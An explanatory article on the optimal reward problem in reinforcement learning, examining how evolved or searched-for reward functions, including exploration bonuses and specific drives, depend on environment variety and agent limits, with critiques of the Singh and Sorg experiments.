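# How evolved reward functions depend on the distribution of environments

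## The optimal reward problem and the ways environments can vary

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that makes the agent do best by some other measure, which the agent does not learn from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) posed the problem with evolution in mind in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. An animal's evolutionary success depends on its offspring, but the animal learns from rewards that evolved, such as hunger, pain and pleasure. When researchers simulate this process to search for good rewards, the best one they find sometimes rewards exploring or handling objects, although neither counts towards the other measure. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much it depends on the variety of environments in the search.

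At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state (its position in a maze, say, and whether it is hungry), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. Because an action may lead to reward only much later, many agents keep a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. A square next to food has a high value even if the agent gets no reward for standing on it. The agent learns these values from experience, whereas the reward function, which turns states and actions into rewards, is given from the start.

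An agent's reward can differ from the measure of its success. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program whose builder wants it to win as often as possible. A reward for winning comes only once per game, after dozens of moves, so the program learns slowly from it. The builder may therefore also reward the program for capturing the opponent's queen, caring only about wins but expecting that pursuing the queen may help the program learn to win.

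In evolutionary terms, the builder's count of wins is the fitness function. It scores behaviour over a whole lifetime, meaning one run of a learning agent in one environment, from its initial state to its end. A fitness-based reward gives the agent reward only for events that count as fitness, which for the chess program are wins. Sorg, who writes about engineers rather than animals, calls this the objective reward.

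### The definition and its two loops

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function r∗ in one line. With slightly simpler symbols than theirs, it reads:

r∗ = arg max (over r in R) of 𝔼[F(h)], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, senses, memory and all their settings. R is the reward space, the set of reward functions that the search may choose from, and A(r) is the agent equipped with one of them, r. An environment is written e, and P is the environment distribution, which consists of the environments an agent may be born into and their probabilities. The sign ∼ means "drawn at random from". A lifetime of A(r) in e produces a history h, the full record of what the agent observed and did. The angle brackets stand for this interaction, which can turn out differently each time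 if the agent or the environment involves chance. The fitness function F turns a history into a number. 𝔼 is the average of that number over the environments drawn from P and the histories the agent may produce in each. "Arg max" picks out the r for which this average is highest.

F may be any function of the history, and it need not resemble what the agent maximizes. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the agent discounts future reward, so it values a meal now more than a meal later, while fitness counts all meals equally. The reward r∗ is optimal relative to a particular agent, reward space, fitness function and environment distribution, and changing any one of them may change which reward is optimal.

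As a procedure, the definition amounts to two searches, one inside the other:

1. Pick a reward function r from the reward space.
2. Draw an environment from P and place a newborn agent in it, with a value function that holds only small random numbers.
3. Let the agent live. At every step it observes the state, acts, receives the reward that r assigns and adjusts its value function. Fitness plays no part in this.
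4. At the end of the lifetime, compute the fitness of the history and discard the agent along with everything it learned.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, drawing the environment afresh each time. The average fitness is the score of r.
6. Return to step 1 with another reward function, and when the search ends keep the one with the highest score.

Step 3, the learning within one lifetime, is the inner loop, and the other steps make up the outer loop. In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues ran the outer loop by dividing the range of possible rewards into a grid and trying every point on it, 3,240 reward functions in one experiment and 54,000 in another. They tested each reward function with a range of learning and exploration rates and counted the best result, so that no reward would lose because of poorly chosen settings. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and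 colleagues (2020) used gradients instead of a grid. Their reward function is a neural network. They estimate how a small change in its weights would alter the agent's learning and, through that learning, its fitness over the lifetime, then adjust the weights in the direction that increases fitness. A genetic algorithm would also work, since the definition allows any method for the outer loop, biological or otherwise.

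Singh and colleagues base their main hypothesis on the fact that only the reward function survives from one lifetime to the next. They expect the reward to capture regularities across environments, and the value function to capture what is particular to the one environment in which the agent lives. In one of the 2009 experiments, food and water are in two corners of a grid, and the corners vary between agents. The reward can include the need to drink because it is the same in every grid, but each agent has to learn the way to the water in its own grid. The hypothesis also covers the agent's own build, which is the same in every environment and is therefore another regularity the reward can capture.

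### What the definition guarantees

If the reward space R includes the fitness-based reward, the optimal reward does at least as well as the fitness-based reward, because the optimal reward is the highest-scoring reward in R. Singh and colleagues require R to include the fitness-based reward for this reason, and Sorg states the guarantee with the same condition.

The guarantee is weak, since it allows a tie. It also concerns average fitness over P, so the winning reward function may do badly in some of the environments and worse still in any that P leaves out. Finally, it holds exactly only for the true maximum, whereas real searches test a finite list of reward functions on a finite sample of lifetimes.

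A gap between the optimal and the fitness-based reward shows that some other reward helps, but one has to examine that reward to see what it encourages. In one of Sorg's experiments, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm is worth 0.04 units of fitness and a fish 1.0, but to catch a fish the agent must first pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched over rewards that consist of three numbers, one for each level of hunger, and repeated the search for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The best reward beat the best fitness-based one at every length. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it strongly rewarded eating worms and heavily penalized eating fish, because the agent could learn to fish in that time but would not live long enough to benefit. The optimal reward therefore ranked the two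 foods in the opposite order from fitness. Curiosity can't explain this, since no reward in that search space could have encouraged novelty.

### Three kinds of variation

Environments can vary between lifetimes. In Zheng and colleagues' Empty Rooms task, an invisible goal is in a new place for each new agent but stays there for the agent's whole lifetime of 200 attempts, so an agent that has found the goal doesn't need to search again.

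An environment can also change within a lifetime, in which case researchers call it non-stationary. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, a good object and a bad object swap payoffs every 250 attempts in a life of 1,000. After a swap, what the agent had learned about them is wrong, and an agent that has stopped checking will lose reward.

Finally, chance events can occur inside one fixed environment. In the foraging experiment of Singh and colleagues, a new worm appears at a random place whenever the agent eats the old one. The rules never change, but the agent has to keep searching all its life because it cannot see where the next worm is.

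Researchers often call all three "a distribution of environments". Singh and colleagues use the phrase for the foraging experiment, reasoning that each random sequence of worms makes a different environment. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, describe what appears to be the same experiment as a study of a limited agent in a single environment. The weights of the best reward match to the third decimal. Experiments can also mix the kinds. In the Boxes experiment of Singh and colleagues, the positions of two food boxes vary between lifetimes, and in one condition food appears only in the second half of each lifetime.

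The loose usage has a mathematical justification. As Sorg points out, a distribution of environments is equivalent to a single environment that begins with a random draw of which possible world the agent is in. Change within a lifetime can be redescribed the same way if the state includes the date. The number of environments therefore can't matter by itself, because many can always be redescribed as one. But the redescription doesn't change which facts the agent lacks at birth, whether it can discover them, or how long they stay true once it has. The three cases differ a good deal in these respects. If a fact holds for life, the agent benefits from a burst of exploration and then none, but if the fact expires, it benefits from looking again. If outcomes vary by pure chance, with nothing hidden behind them, exploration has no benefit once the agent knows the odds.

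The breadth of a distribution is how much its environments differ in ways that change what the agent should do. A distribution can therefore contain many environments and still be narrow, as with a thousand mazes that differ only in the colour of their walls, where the same behaviour is best in all of them.

### Exploration bonuses, generic drives and specific drives

An exploration bonus rewards an agent for novelty, for doing something it hasn't done recently, or for surprise, regardless of how much fitness it gains. Designers usually multiply the bonus by a weight β and add it to the reward for fitness.

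A visit-count bonus equals β / √n(s, a), where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The bonus shrinks with each visit, and on the hundredth it is a tenth of what it was on the first.

Singh and colleagues use a recency bonus of β (1 − 1/c(s, a)), where c(s, a) is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The bonus is zero for an action last taken one step ago and 0.9β for one last taken ten steps ago, however often the agent has taken either before. Because the bonus rises again while an action goes unused, it suits an environment where old knowledge becomes outdated.

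A prediction-error bonus is β ‖ŝ − s′‖², a multiple of the squared distance between the next state ŝ that the agent predicted and the state s′ that followed. It draws the agent towards whatever its model of the world gets wrong. Noise is a known problem for this bonus. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell mention agents that become fixated on noisy television screens, where the bonus continues indefinitely because the next picture is never predictable. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, proposed a reward that depends on changes in the prediction error. Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that such an agent is rewarded for improving its predictions, not for making correct ones. Its predictions of static can't improve, so it should soon stop receiving reward for watching the screen.

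An agent may explore without any such bonus. Suppose its values all start near zero and its reward is slightly negative whenever it is hungry. Each action it tries then looks worse than those it has not tried, so it tries them all. Singh and colleagues found that their best fitness-based rewards produced exploration in this way, so exploratory behaviour is poor evidence of a reward for exploring.

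All three bonuses are generic drives, meaning that one can define them without naming any object in a particular environment. A specific drive is a reward for a particular kind of thing or state, such as water or an opened box. In the grid with food and water, for example, fitness comes only from eating, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. The psychologists' term "intrinsic motivation" can cover both kinds of drive. Singh and colleagues count rewards for opening boxes and for novelty as intrinsic because both relate to fitness only indirectly. Yet the box reward is worthless in a world without boxes, where the novelty reward may still be useful.

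There are three competing explanations for why a search sometimes produces a reward for exploring. The first is that varied environments select for curiosity, because an agent that cannot know at birth where its fitness will come from needs a reason to find out. The second, from Sorg and colleagues, is that such rewards compensate for the agent's limits, such as a short life, poor senses, a wrong model or shallow planning, and that an agent without limits would not need them. The third, closest to the hypothesis of Singh and colleagues, is that the search encodes in the reward whatever the environments share, whether general or specific. It would therefore produce curiosity if exploring increases fitness in all of them, just as it would produce a reward for water if water increases fitness in all of them.

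## The view that varied environments select for curiosity

Animals put effort into exploring. Singh and colleagues list findings that puzzled twentieth-century psychologists: hungry rats sometimes preferred an unfamiliar space to food, rats crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no reward for solving them.

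Clark Hull's drive theory, among the most influential accounts of motivation, could not easily explain curiosity. Hull held that all behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or because the animal has learned to connect the behaviour with meeting a need. But children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little time to learn such a connection. A learned reward also loses its appeal unless it continues to be paired with food or whatever else made it rewarding, whereas the chance to explore stays attractive. Singh and colleagues conclude that the motive is innate. If so, evolution must have favoured it for some reason, and one proposal is that curiosity is useful because animals cannot know in advance what kind of environment they will be born into.

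### Why a reward would leave out the particulars

Evolution fixes an animal's reward function before the animal is born, so the reward can't depend on facts that differ from one birthplace to the next. Suppose food comes in two boxes, which stand in two of the four corners of a room, and all six arrangements are equally likely. Each corner has a box in three of the six, so an innate reward for going to any particular corner would send half of all agents to an empty one. An innate reward for opening boxes is useful in all six arrangements, provided the agent can learn where its boxes are.

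The same reasoning applies if the environments differ more. Suppose food comes in boxes in some places, under stones in others and inside shells in the rest. A reward for opening boxes then has the same defect as a reward for visiting the north-east corner, because it helps some agents and wastes the time of the others. A reward for trying whatever one hasn't tried yet could still help everywhere. On this view, as the distribution gets broader, fewer specific drives are worth having on average, which leaves generic drives such as curiosity.

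A generic drive must also be computable wherever the agent is born. Singh and colleagues point out that an animal's internal environment, meaning everything inside the animal that its learning system has to deal with, varies little between individuals. An agent that remembers its own actions can tell in any maze or forest whether it has done something before. Singh and colleagues think this explains why the standard examples of intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity and surprise, so often depend on internal states.

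The argument shows that an evolved reward should not contain the location of the food if the location varies, but it does not settle whether the reward should contain an exploration bonus. That depends on the risk and effort of exploring and on what there is to find. Curiosity may be harmful in a place full of predators, however much that place differs from others. The hypothesis of Singh and colleagues is also broader than curiosity, since they expect some regularities across environments to produce rewards for things such as food, and others to produce rewards for play and exploration. They ran two experiments that are relevant to the second expectation.

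### The Boxes experiment

The Boxes environment is a six-by-six grid. Barriers with gaps divide it into four three-by-three rooms. Two boxes sit in two of the grid's four corners, chosen at random for each agent and fixed for its lifetime. The agent can move north, south, east or west, though moves sometimes fail at random. It can also open a box or eat.

A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one time step and then fully open, at which point the food, which Singh and colleagues describe as prey, escapes. The agent can therefore eat only while the box is half-open. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, and once closed it contains food again. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and satiates it for one step before it becomes hungry again.

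The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ = 0.99 makes later reward count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but acts at random with a small probability ε.

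Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the two boxes, but not on the agent's location. Only seven combinations of hunger and box states can occur, so a reward function is a list of seven numbers, each between −1 and 1. They tested 54,000 of these lists and reported means over 200 sampled environments.

Singh and colleagues ran the whole search twice. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the step condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The researchers meant this first half of life as an extreme version of childhood, when an agent can play but can't yet gain fitness.

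In both conditions the best reward function beat the best fitness-based one. The 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues puts the significance of such differences at p < 10⁻⁵. These are the winning rewards:

| State of the agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
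| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A fitness-based reward may use only two values, one for being satiated and one for being hungry. The other rewards may assign a different value to each of the seven states. Both winning rewards give a hungry agent a higher value when a box is half-open than when neither box is.

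This difference produces play in the step condition. Before any food exists, the agent is always hungry, so the winning reward gives it either −0.05 or −0.01, and it can get −0.01 only by opening a box. Over the first 10,000 steps the agent therefore learns where its boxes are, how to reach them and how to open them. When food appears, it only has to learn to eat it.

An agent with the best fitness-based reward gets −0.01 in every state during the same period. The penalty makes it explore at first, but since every state is equally bad, its estimates drift towards about −1 everywhere, and the agent has no reason to go near a box. In the 2009 paper's fitness curves, from step 10,000 onwards, fitness under the best reward rises at a nearly constant rate, while under the fitness-based reward it rises slowly at first and then faster, as the agent learns that boxes lead to food.

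The step condition also reproduces the psychologists' case against Hull. The agent opens boxes for 10,000 steps although no box has ever contained food, so it can't have learned to like opening them by association with eating. The reward also has to persist, and Singh and colleagues contrast it with a shaping reward, which is an extra reward designed to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end. A shaping reward's influence wears off as the agent learns, so a shaping reward for handling boxes would be useful only if its influence lasted until the food arrived.

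Agents with the best reward also ate differently. They ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both, while agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close. The top two rows of the table show why. In the constant condition, a meal earns 0.7 if the other box is open and only 0.3 if it is closed, although the two meals are worth the same in fitness. The other box is likely to be open only if the agent has been there recently, so the difference favours agents that keep moving between the boxes.

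Running between the boxes increases fitness only because of how fast they close. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk between boxes takes fewer than ten, averaged over the six arrangements. Singh and colleagues experimented to find a closing probability that would make the walk shorter than the closing time. This choice is legitimate for their purpose, which was to show that such rewards can emerge, but the result does not show how often they would emerge in environments that nobody had adjusted.

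### How much the winning numbers can bear

Singh and colleagues expected the effect of play to appear in both conditions but to be "more striking" in the step condition, where rewards for eating don't help for half the agent's life. In the winning reward functions, however, the effect seems stronger in the constant condition. There, opening a box while the other is open raises the agent's reward from −0.05 to 0.2, a gain of 0.25. If the other box is closed, the gain is 0.12. In the step condition, the gain is 0.04 in either case.

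A difference in scale explains only a little of this discrepancy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number makes almost no difference to what a Q-learning agent does, so the raw numbers in two reward functions aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison divides the gain from opening a box by the reward for a meal. With the other box open, opening a box is worth about 36% of a meal in the constant condition and 8% in the step condition. With the other box closed, it is worth 40% and 13%.

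Adding the same number c to every reward leaves the best long-run behaviour unchanged, but Sorg notes that it alters how a Q-learning agent explores early on, because it shifts the discounted sum of rewards by c/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, the shift is 100c. A hungry agent that gets −0.05 at every step will come to value its familiar states at about −5, while anything untried stays near zero. This difference strongly encourages the agent to explore, and in the step condition the winning reward applies the penalty in nearly every hungry state. Some of the exploration in that condition may therefore come from the general penalty. If so, the extra reward for a half-open box understates how much the reward function as a whole encourages the agent to explore.

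The search was also coarse. If the 54,000 reward functions covered every combination of the values tested, each of the seven numbers had fewer than five possible values on average, in a range from −1 to 1. Singh and colleagues chose those values based on earlier runs. They report one winner for each condition and don't say how close the others came. In the 2009 paper's food-and-water experiment, they plotted fitness against the size of the thirst penalty and found a narrow peak. They published no such plot for Boxes, so a reward of 0.02 for a half-open box might do almost as well as 0.2.

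A more basic reason not to treat the size of the reward as the strength of the drive is that a larger reward doesn't always change behavior. In the first half of life in the step condition, there is no food, so nothing competes with opening boxes. A gain of 0.04 is enough to make opening boxes the best thing an agent can do, and a gain of 0.4 would have the same effect. Once there is food, too large a gain becomes harmful. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept both boxes open for even longer than the winner did, but those agents opened boxes without taking the time to eat. A small gain may therefore be safer in the second half of life while still being large enough for the first.

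Their expectation may have been about behaviour, but that can't be checked either, because they plotted how long agents kept both boxes open only for the step condition. The table does support the more modest finding that, in both conditions, the search produced a reward that makes opening a box worthwhile in itself. It isn't evidence for or against the idea that play matters more when food comes late.

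Calling the result curiosity, as the 2009 paper does, is also a stretch. An agent earns the same reward for a half-open box on the thousandth opening as on the first, even if it runs the same circuit all its life, so the reward gives it a specific drive for boxes. This fits the argument from variety as far as corners and boxes are concerned, since the corners vary while the boxes stay the same. Extending the argument to novelty in general would require an experiment in which the reward can respond to novelty.

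### The foraging experiment

The second experiment of Singh and colleagues has such a reward. The environment is a three-by-three grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor, with walls between the rows. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right-hand end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random, and stays there until the agent eats it. The agent observes its own position and whether it is hungry, but it can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Each worm eaten adds one to fitness, and a lifetime is 10,000 steps.

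This agent plans ahead, unlike the one in the Boxes experiment. It builds a model of its world by counting. If it has taken an action in some state ten times, and three of those times led to a particular next state, it estimates the probability of that outcome as three in ten. For an action it has never tried, it assumes that nothing will happen. At every step it works out the best plan under its current model and follows it, breaking ties between actions at random.

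The reward function has two parts:

r(s, a) = β_F φ_F(s) + β_c (1 − 1/c(s, a))

The feature φ_F(s) is 1 when the agent is satiated and 0 otherwise, so β_F is the weight on eating. The recency bonus, also called inverse-recency, grows while an action goes unused, and β_c is its weight. Because only the ratio of the two weights affects what this agent does, Singh and colleagues searched over pairs whose squares add up to one. They separately tested an agent with both weights at zero, which has no preferences and moves at random.

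| Reward | Weight on eating, β_F | Weight on recency, β_c | Mean worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 ± 0.868 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 ± 0.037 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 ± 13.685 |

The means are over 200 sampled environments. Singh and colleagues label the figures after the ± signs as standard deviations, but they are probably standard errors or confidence intervals. Agents eat only whole worms, so counts that average 1.086 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.28.

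The agent with the fitness-based reward does far worse than one that moves at random, even though it plans, because its model is wrong about where food will be. Suppose it wanders into the top corridor and eats a worm there. The next worm is in the middle or bottom corridor, but the agent goes back to the top one because it has never found food anywhere else. Each wasted visit lowers its estimate of the chance of finding a worm there, though never to zero, and its estimate for the other corridors is already zero. So it keeps returning to the one corridor where the worm cannot be. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food where the agent has found it before.

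An average of 1.086 suggests that most of these agents ate one worm and then got stuck permanently. A longer lifetime hardly helps. Sorg and colleagues ran an experiment with what appears to be the same grid and agent for 200,000 steps, twenty times as long, and measured 0.0000086 worms per step under the fitness-based reward, which is fewer than two worms per lifetime.

The recency bonus gets the agent out of the trap. Just after a visit to the top corridor, the moves that led there earn little bonus, while moves in the other two corridors have had time to regain theirs, so the agent goes where it hasn't been for a while. Singh and colleagues liken the result to depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before starting another. The agent's model still predicts food in the wrong places, but the bonus is large enough to override those predictions.

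The random agent is a useful comparison because it also explores all its life, but unsystematically. It ate about 60 worms, so persistence alone explains much of the escape from the trap. The agent with the best reward ate almost seven times as many, which Singh and colleagues attribute to its systematic search.

The best weights put nearly seven times as much on recency as on eating, and the gap in the reward the agent actually receives is much larger. The agent eats one worm every 24 steps or so and gets 0.147 for it. An action it last took 20 steps ago gives 0.94, and it can get a bonus of about that size at almost every step, so nearly all of its reward comes from exploring. It still eats when it reaches a worm because its choices depend on the differences in reward between actions. An action unused for 40 steps gives only about 0.025 more than one unused for 20, and the 0.147 for eating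 easily outweighs that.

This is a generic drive, and it emerged by a wide margin. Singh and colleagues included the recency feature in the reward space because they expected it to help. The search determined the feature's weight, which could have been zero.

### Two experiments without a control

It is less clear that variety had anything to do with the exploration bonus. The foraging environments differ only in the order in which worms appear. The grid, the movements and the way to eat are the same for every agent. Whatever the order, an agent that can't see the worm should check the two ends where it hasn't just eaten. The search chose a strong exploration bonus even though the distribution of environments was about as narrow as it could be.

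The worm's movements could reasonably be counted as a kind of variety, since the agent never knows where the next worm will be. But the claim would then be that hidden and changing facts within a lifetime select for curiosity, and an agent could face those even if only one environment existed. Singh and colleagues also say that intrinsic rewards make up for an agent's limits, and the agent in this experiment is clearly limited, since it can't see the worm and has the wrong kind of model.

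The Boxes environments vary somewhat, because the way to the food depends on which corners the boxes are in. The search there produced a specific drive, a reward for boxes, while the search in the narrower foraging distribution produced a reward for novelty. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from variety, but it is weak evidence because neither search could choose between a specific and a generic drive. The Boxes reward space contained no reward for novelty, and the foraging one contained only eating and recency.

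The larger problem is that neither experiment changes the breadth of its distribution. The two conditions of the Boxes experiment differ in when food appears and in how long agents live, but the boxes are in random corners in both. Testing whether variety matters would require comparing a search over varied environments with a search over a single one, with everything else kept the same. Singh and colleagues did not run that comparison, and neither did Barto and colleagues when they later described the Boxes experiment with the same table of rewards.

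The simplest test would put the boxes in the same two corners for every agent. The search might well still find a reward function that rewards opening them. Each agent starts with an empty value function, so it has to find its boxes even if its ancestors' boxes were in the same place, and it still has to open a box before it can eat. If the reward for half-open boxes still evolved with the corners fixed, that would suggest variety did not produce it.

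Even this control would not test the view fairly if the reward ignores location. According to the view, evolution builds in "go to the north-east corner" when the food is always there, and something more general only when it isn't. But no reward in the Boxes reward space can refer to a corner, so the search could not have stored the location even if it had never changed. A fair test would let the reward depend on the agent's position. If the view is right, the search with fixed corners will mainly reward squares on the way to the boxes, and the reward for handling boxes will matter more as the number of arrangements rises from one to six. This search would have been infeasible with the method Singh and colleagues used. With 36 squares and seven combinations of hunger and box states, a reward function would have about 250 parameters, and their grid was already coarse with seven.

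A control for the foraging experiment would be easier to run. Every agent could get the same repeating sequence of worms, such as top, middle, bottom. The agent would still be unable to see the worm, and its model would still lead it back to the last place where it ate. The recency bonus would very probably still win, even with no variation between environments, because checking the corridors in turn is the best way to find worms that appear in that order.

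## The view that curiosity makes up for the agent's limits

If a search can select an exploration bonus even when the environments hardly vary, variety can't be the only reason for the bonus. Sorg and colleagues claim that a reward other than the fitness-based one helps only if the agent is limited in some way, and that the kind of limit determines which reward helps. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) finds the advantages of novelty bonuses unclear in many situations and suggests limited reasoning and senses as an explanation.

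### What counts as a limit

An agent's behavior can be described as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history. Sorg and colleagues call the set of all such rules unbounded. Because computation is finite, a designer can build only some of them. An agent from this bounded set may perform worse than the best rule for its environment.

Write V(r, θ) for the expected fitness of an agent with reward r and design θ, where θ covers everything except the reward, such as the learning rate and how far ahead the agent plans. Let r_F be the fitness-based reward, R the reward space, Θ the designs that someone could build and Θ̄ all conceivable designs. Then:

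max (θ in Θ) V(r_F, θ) ≤ max (r in R, θ in Θ) V(r, θ) ≤ max (θ in Θ̄) V(r_F, θ)

The left-hand term is V for the best buildable agent with the fitness-based reward. The first inequality holds because letting the reward vary as well can't lower the maximum. The second holds because V depends only on what an agent does. Whatever the agent's reward, its behaviour is one of the rules in the unbounded set, so its V can't exceed that of the best rule in the set.

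Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the first inequality is strict for many environments and many kinds of limit. They also conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward, although the 2010 paper, as printed, states this for the wrong pair of agents. Sorg states it for the right pair in his thesis, without hedging. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) list as a known result that solving the optimal reward problem "only helps limited agents".

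This part of the claim is close to true by definition. If "unlimited" means "already behaves as well as possible", any gain from a new reward proves that the agent was limited, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can measure how much each reward helps with each limit.

### Five experiments in fixed environments

The 2010 paper has five experiments, each with a different limit on the agent. The environment is fixed in all five. Chance events differ from run to run, but the layout and rules are the same for every agent.

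In the first, the agent lives in the three-corridor foraging grid and can see the worm wherever it is. It learns a model of the grid by counting, as before, but plans only d steps ahead. Seeing a reward from the worst starting position takes eight steps of planning, so an agent with a smaller d sometimes finds no reward within its horizon and moves at random. The reward space combines eating with the recency bonus. Sorg and colleagues searched it separately for each d from 0 to 9 and tested the best reward functions over 200,000 steps.

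In the second experiment, the worm is hidden, and an agent with the fitness-based reward keeps returning to the corridor where it last ate. The agent plans as far ahead as it needs to, but its model doesn't record which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

In the third experiment, called Dark Room, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners, and the short path between them goes through two dark squares that the agent can't tell apart. The agent's model represents these squares as one place, so it predicts that the agent will sometimes come out on the other side. With the fitness-based reward, the agent therefore keeps entering the dark room and leaving on the same side. The fourth experiment, Windy, replaces the dark room with a fan that blows the agent away from the worm and makes 95% of its moves on the fan's square fail. In the agent's model, the effect of a move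 doesn't depend on where the worm is, so the agent keeps trying to get past the fan. In both experiments, a longer path avoids the dark room or the fan.

The reward space for Dark Room and Windy has three terms: eating, a visit-count bonus that fades with experience, and the recent error of the agent's model. The error term averages the model's mistakes over time, so errors due to chance tend to cancel out, but errors due to a wrong model don't.

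The fifth experiment uses Acrobot, a standard test problem in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line using only a motor at the elbow. Fitness is the negative of the number of steps the agent needs to succeed 50 times. The agent uses Q-learning and stores its values coarsely, dividing each joint angle and speed into k bins. Its reward can include the height of the tip.

| Experiment | Agent's limit | Worms per step, fitness-based reward | Worms per step, best reward | Worms per step, comparison agent |
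|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible worm | Plans too few steps ahead | Depends on d | Higher for d between 0 and 8 | Same as fitness-based at d = 8 or more |
| Hidden worm | Model has no memory of corridors checked | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 (remembers corridors) |
| Dark Room | Model merges two squares | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 (best that avoids the room) |
| Windy | Model ignores the worm's effect on the wind | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 (best that avoids the fan) |
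| Acrobot | Coarse value function | Fitness is not in worms | Better at every k tested except 2 | None |

In four of the experiments, fitness depends on long-run performance, so a faster start can't explain the gains. Acrobot is the exception, since the steps an agent wastes while learning lower its fitness.

The best rewards have little in common. A recency bonus does best in the two corridor experiments. In Acrobot, the best reward is roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, a specific drive with no exploration term. In Dark Room, the best weights are 0.267 on eating, 0.047 on the visit-count bonus and −0.963 on model error. The largest term penalizes the agent for being where its model fails, which is nearly the opposite of a prediction-error bonus. Sorg and colleagues included the visit-count bonus because a new agent's model is wrong everywhere, and an agent that only avoided error might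 never learn the grid.

These results support the general claim that a different reward can help a limited agent, but not the narrower idea that limits produce curiosity. Depending on the limit, the best reward may encourage exploring, discourage it in some places, or have nothing to do with it.

### The foraging result without variety

Sorg and colleagues count the worm's random movements as chance events in a single fixed environment. On that view, the two corridor experiments allow a comparison that the original did not, because the grid and the worm's behaviour are the same in both and only the agent changes.

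An agent that sees the worm and plans eight steps ahead gains nothing from a recency bonus. The worm moves just as unpredictably for this agent as for the others, so random movement alone can't make the bonus useful.

Poor eyesight alone doesn't make a recency bonus useful either. The comparison agent in the hidden-worm experiment can't see the worm, but it tracks which corridors it has visited since its last meal and plans accordingly. With no recency bonus, it eats 0.1153 worms per step, which is as good as possible for an agent that can't see the worm. After eating at the end of the top or bottom corridor, the agent does best to try the middle one, five moves away. The worm is there half the time, and otherwise it is in the last corridor, five moves further on, so a meal takes 8.5 steps on average, including one to eat. From the middle corridor the average is 9 steps. The worm spends a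 third of its time in each corridor, which gives one meal every 8.67 steps, or 0.1154 per step.

The bonus is useful because the worm is hidden and the agent's model has no memory. Computing the bonus requires a record of when the agent last took each action in each place. The reward contains this record but the agent's model doesn't, so the search could use the reward to supply some of the memory the agent lacked. Part of the gain probably comes from this extra information. Even with the bonus, the agent achieves only about 65% of what the agent with a proper memory does.

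### What happens as a limit is relaxed

In the visible-worm experiment, a better reward has no benefit at planning depth d = 0, where the agent doesn't plan and so no reward can affect its behavior. The benefit is greatest at an intermediate depth and returns to zero at d = 8. In some cases the best reward adds at least as much fitness as two extra steps of planning would. Sorg and colleagues expect other limits on the agent to produce the same pattern. They report how much fitness the best reward adds at each depth but not its weights, so it isn't clear whether the recency bonus shrinks as planning improves or stays large until the agent no longer needs it.

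A later experiment shows that the pattern depends on which limit one relaxes. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis used nearly the same grid but let the reward adapt during the agent's life. With a visible worm, adapting the reward made no difference at a planning depth of 6, which was enough to reach any worm, but it helped at smaller depths. With a hidden worm and a model that had no memory, adapting the reward helped only slightly when the agent didn't plan and much more when it did. Agents that kept the fitness-based reward did worse with planning than without it, because planning led them to act on the model's mistakes. Relaxing one limit can therefore make a different reward more valuable if another limit remains.

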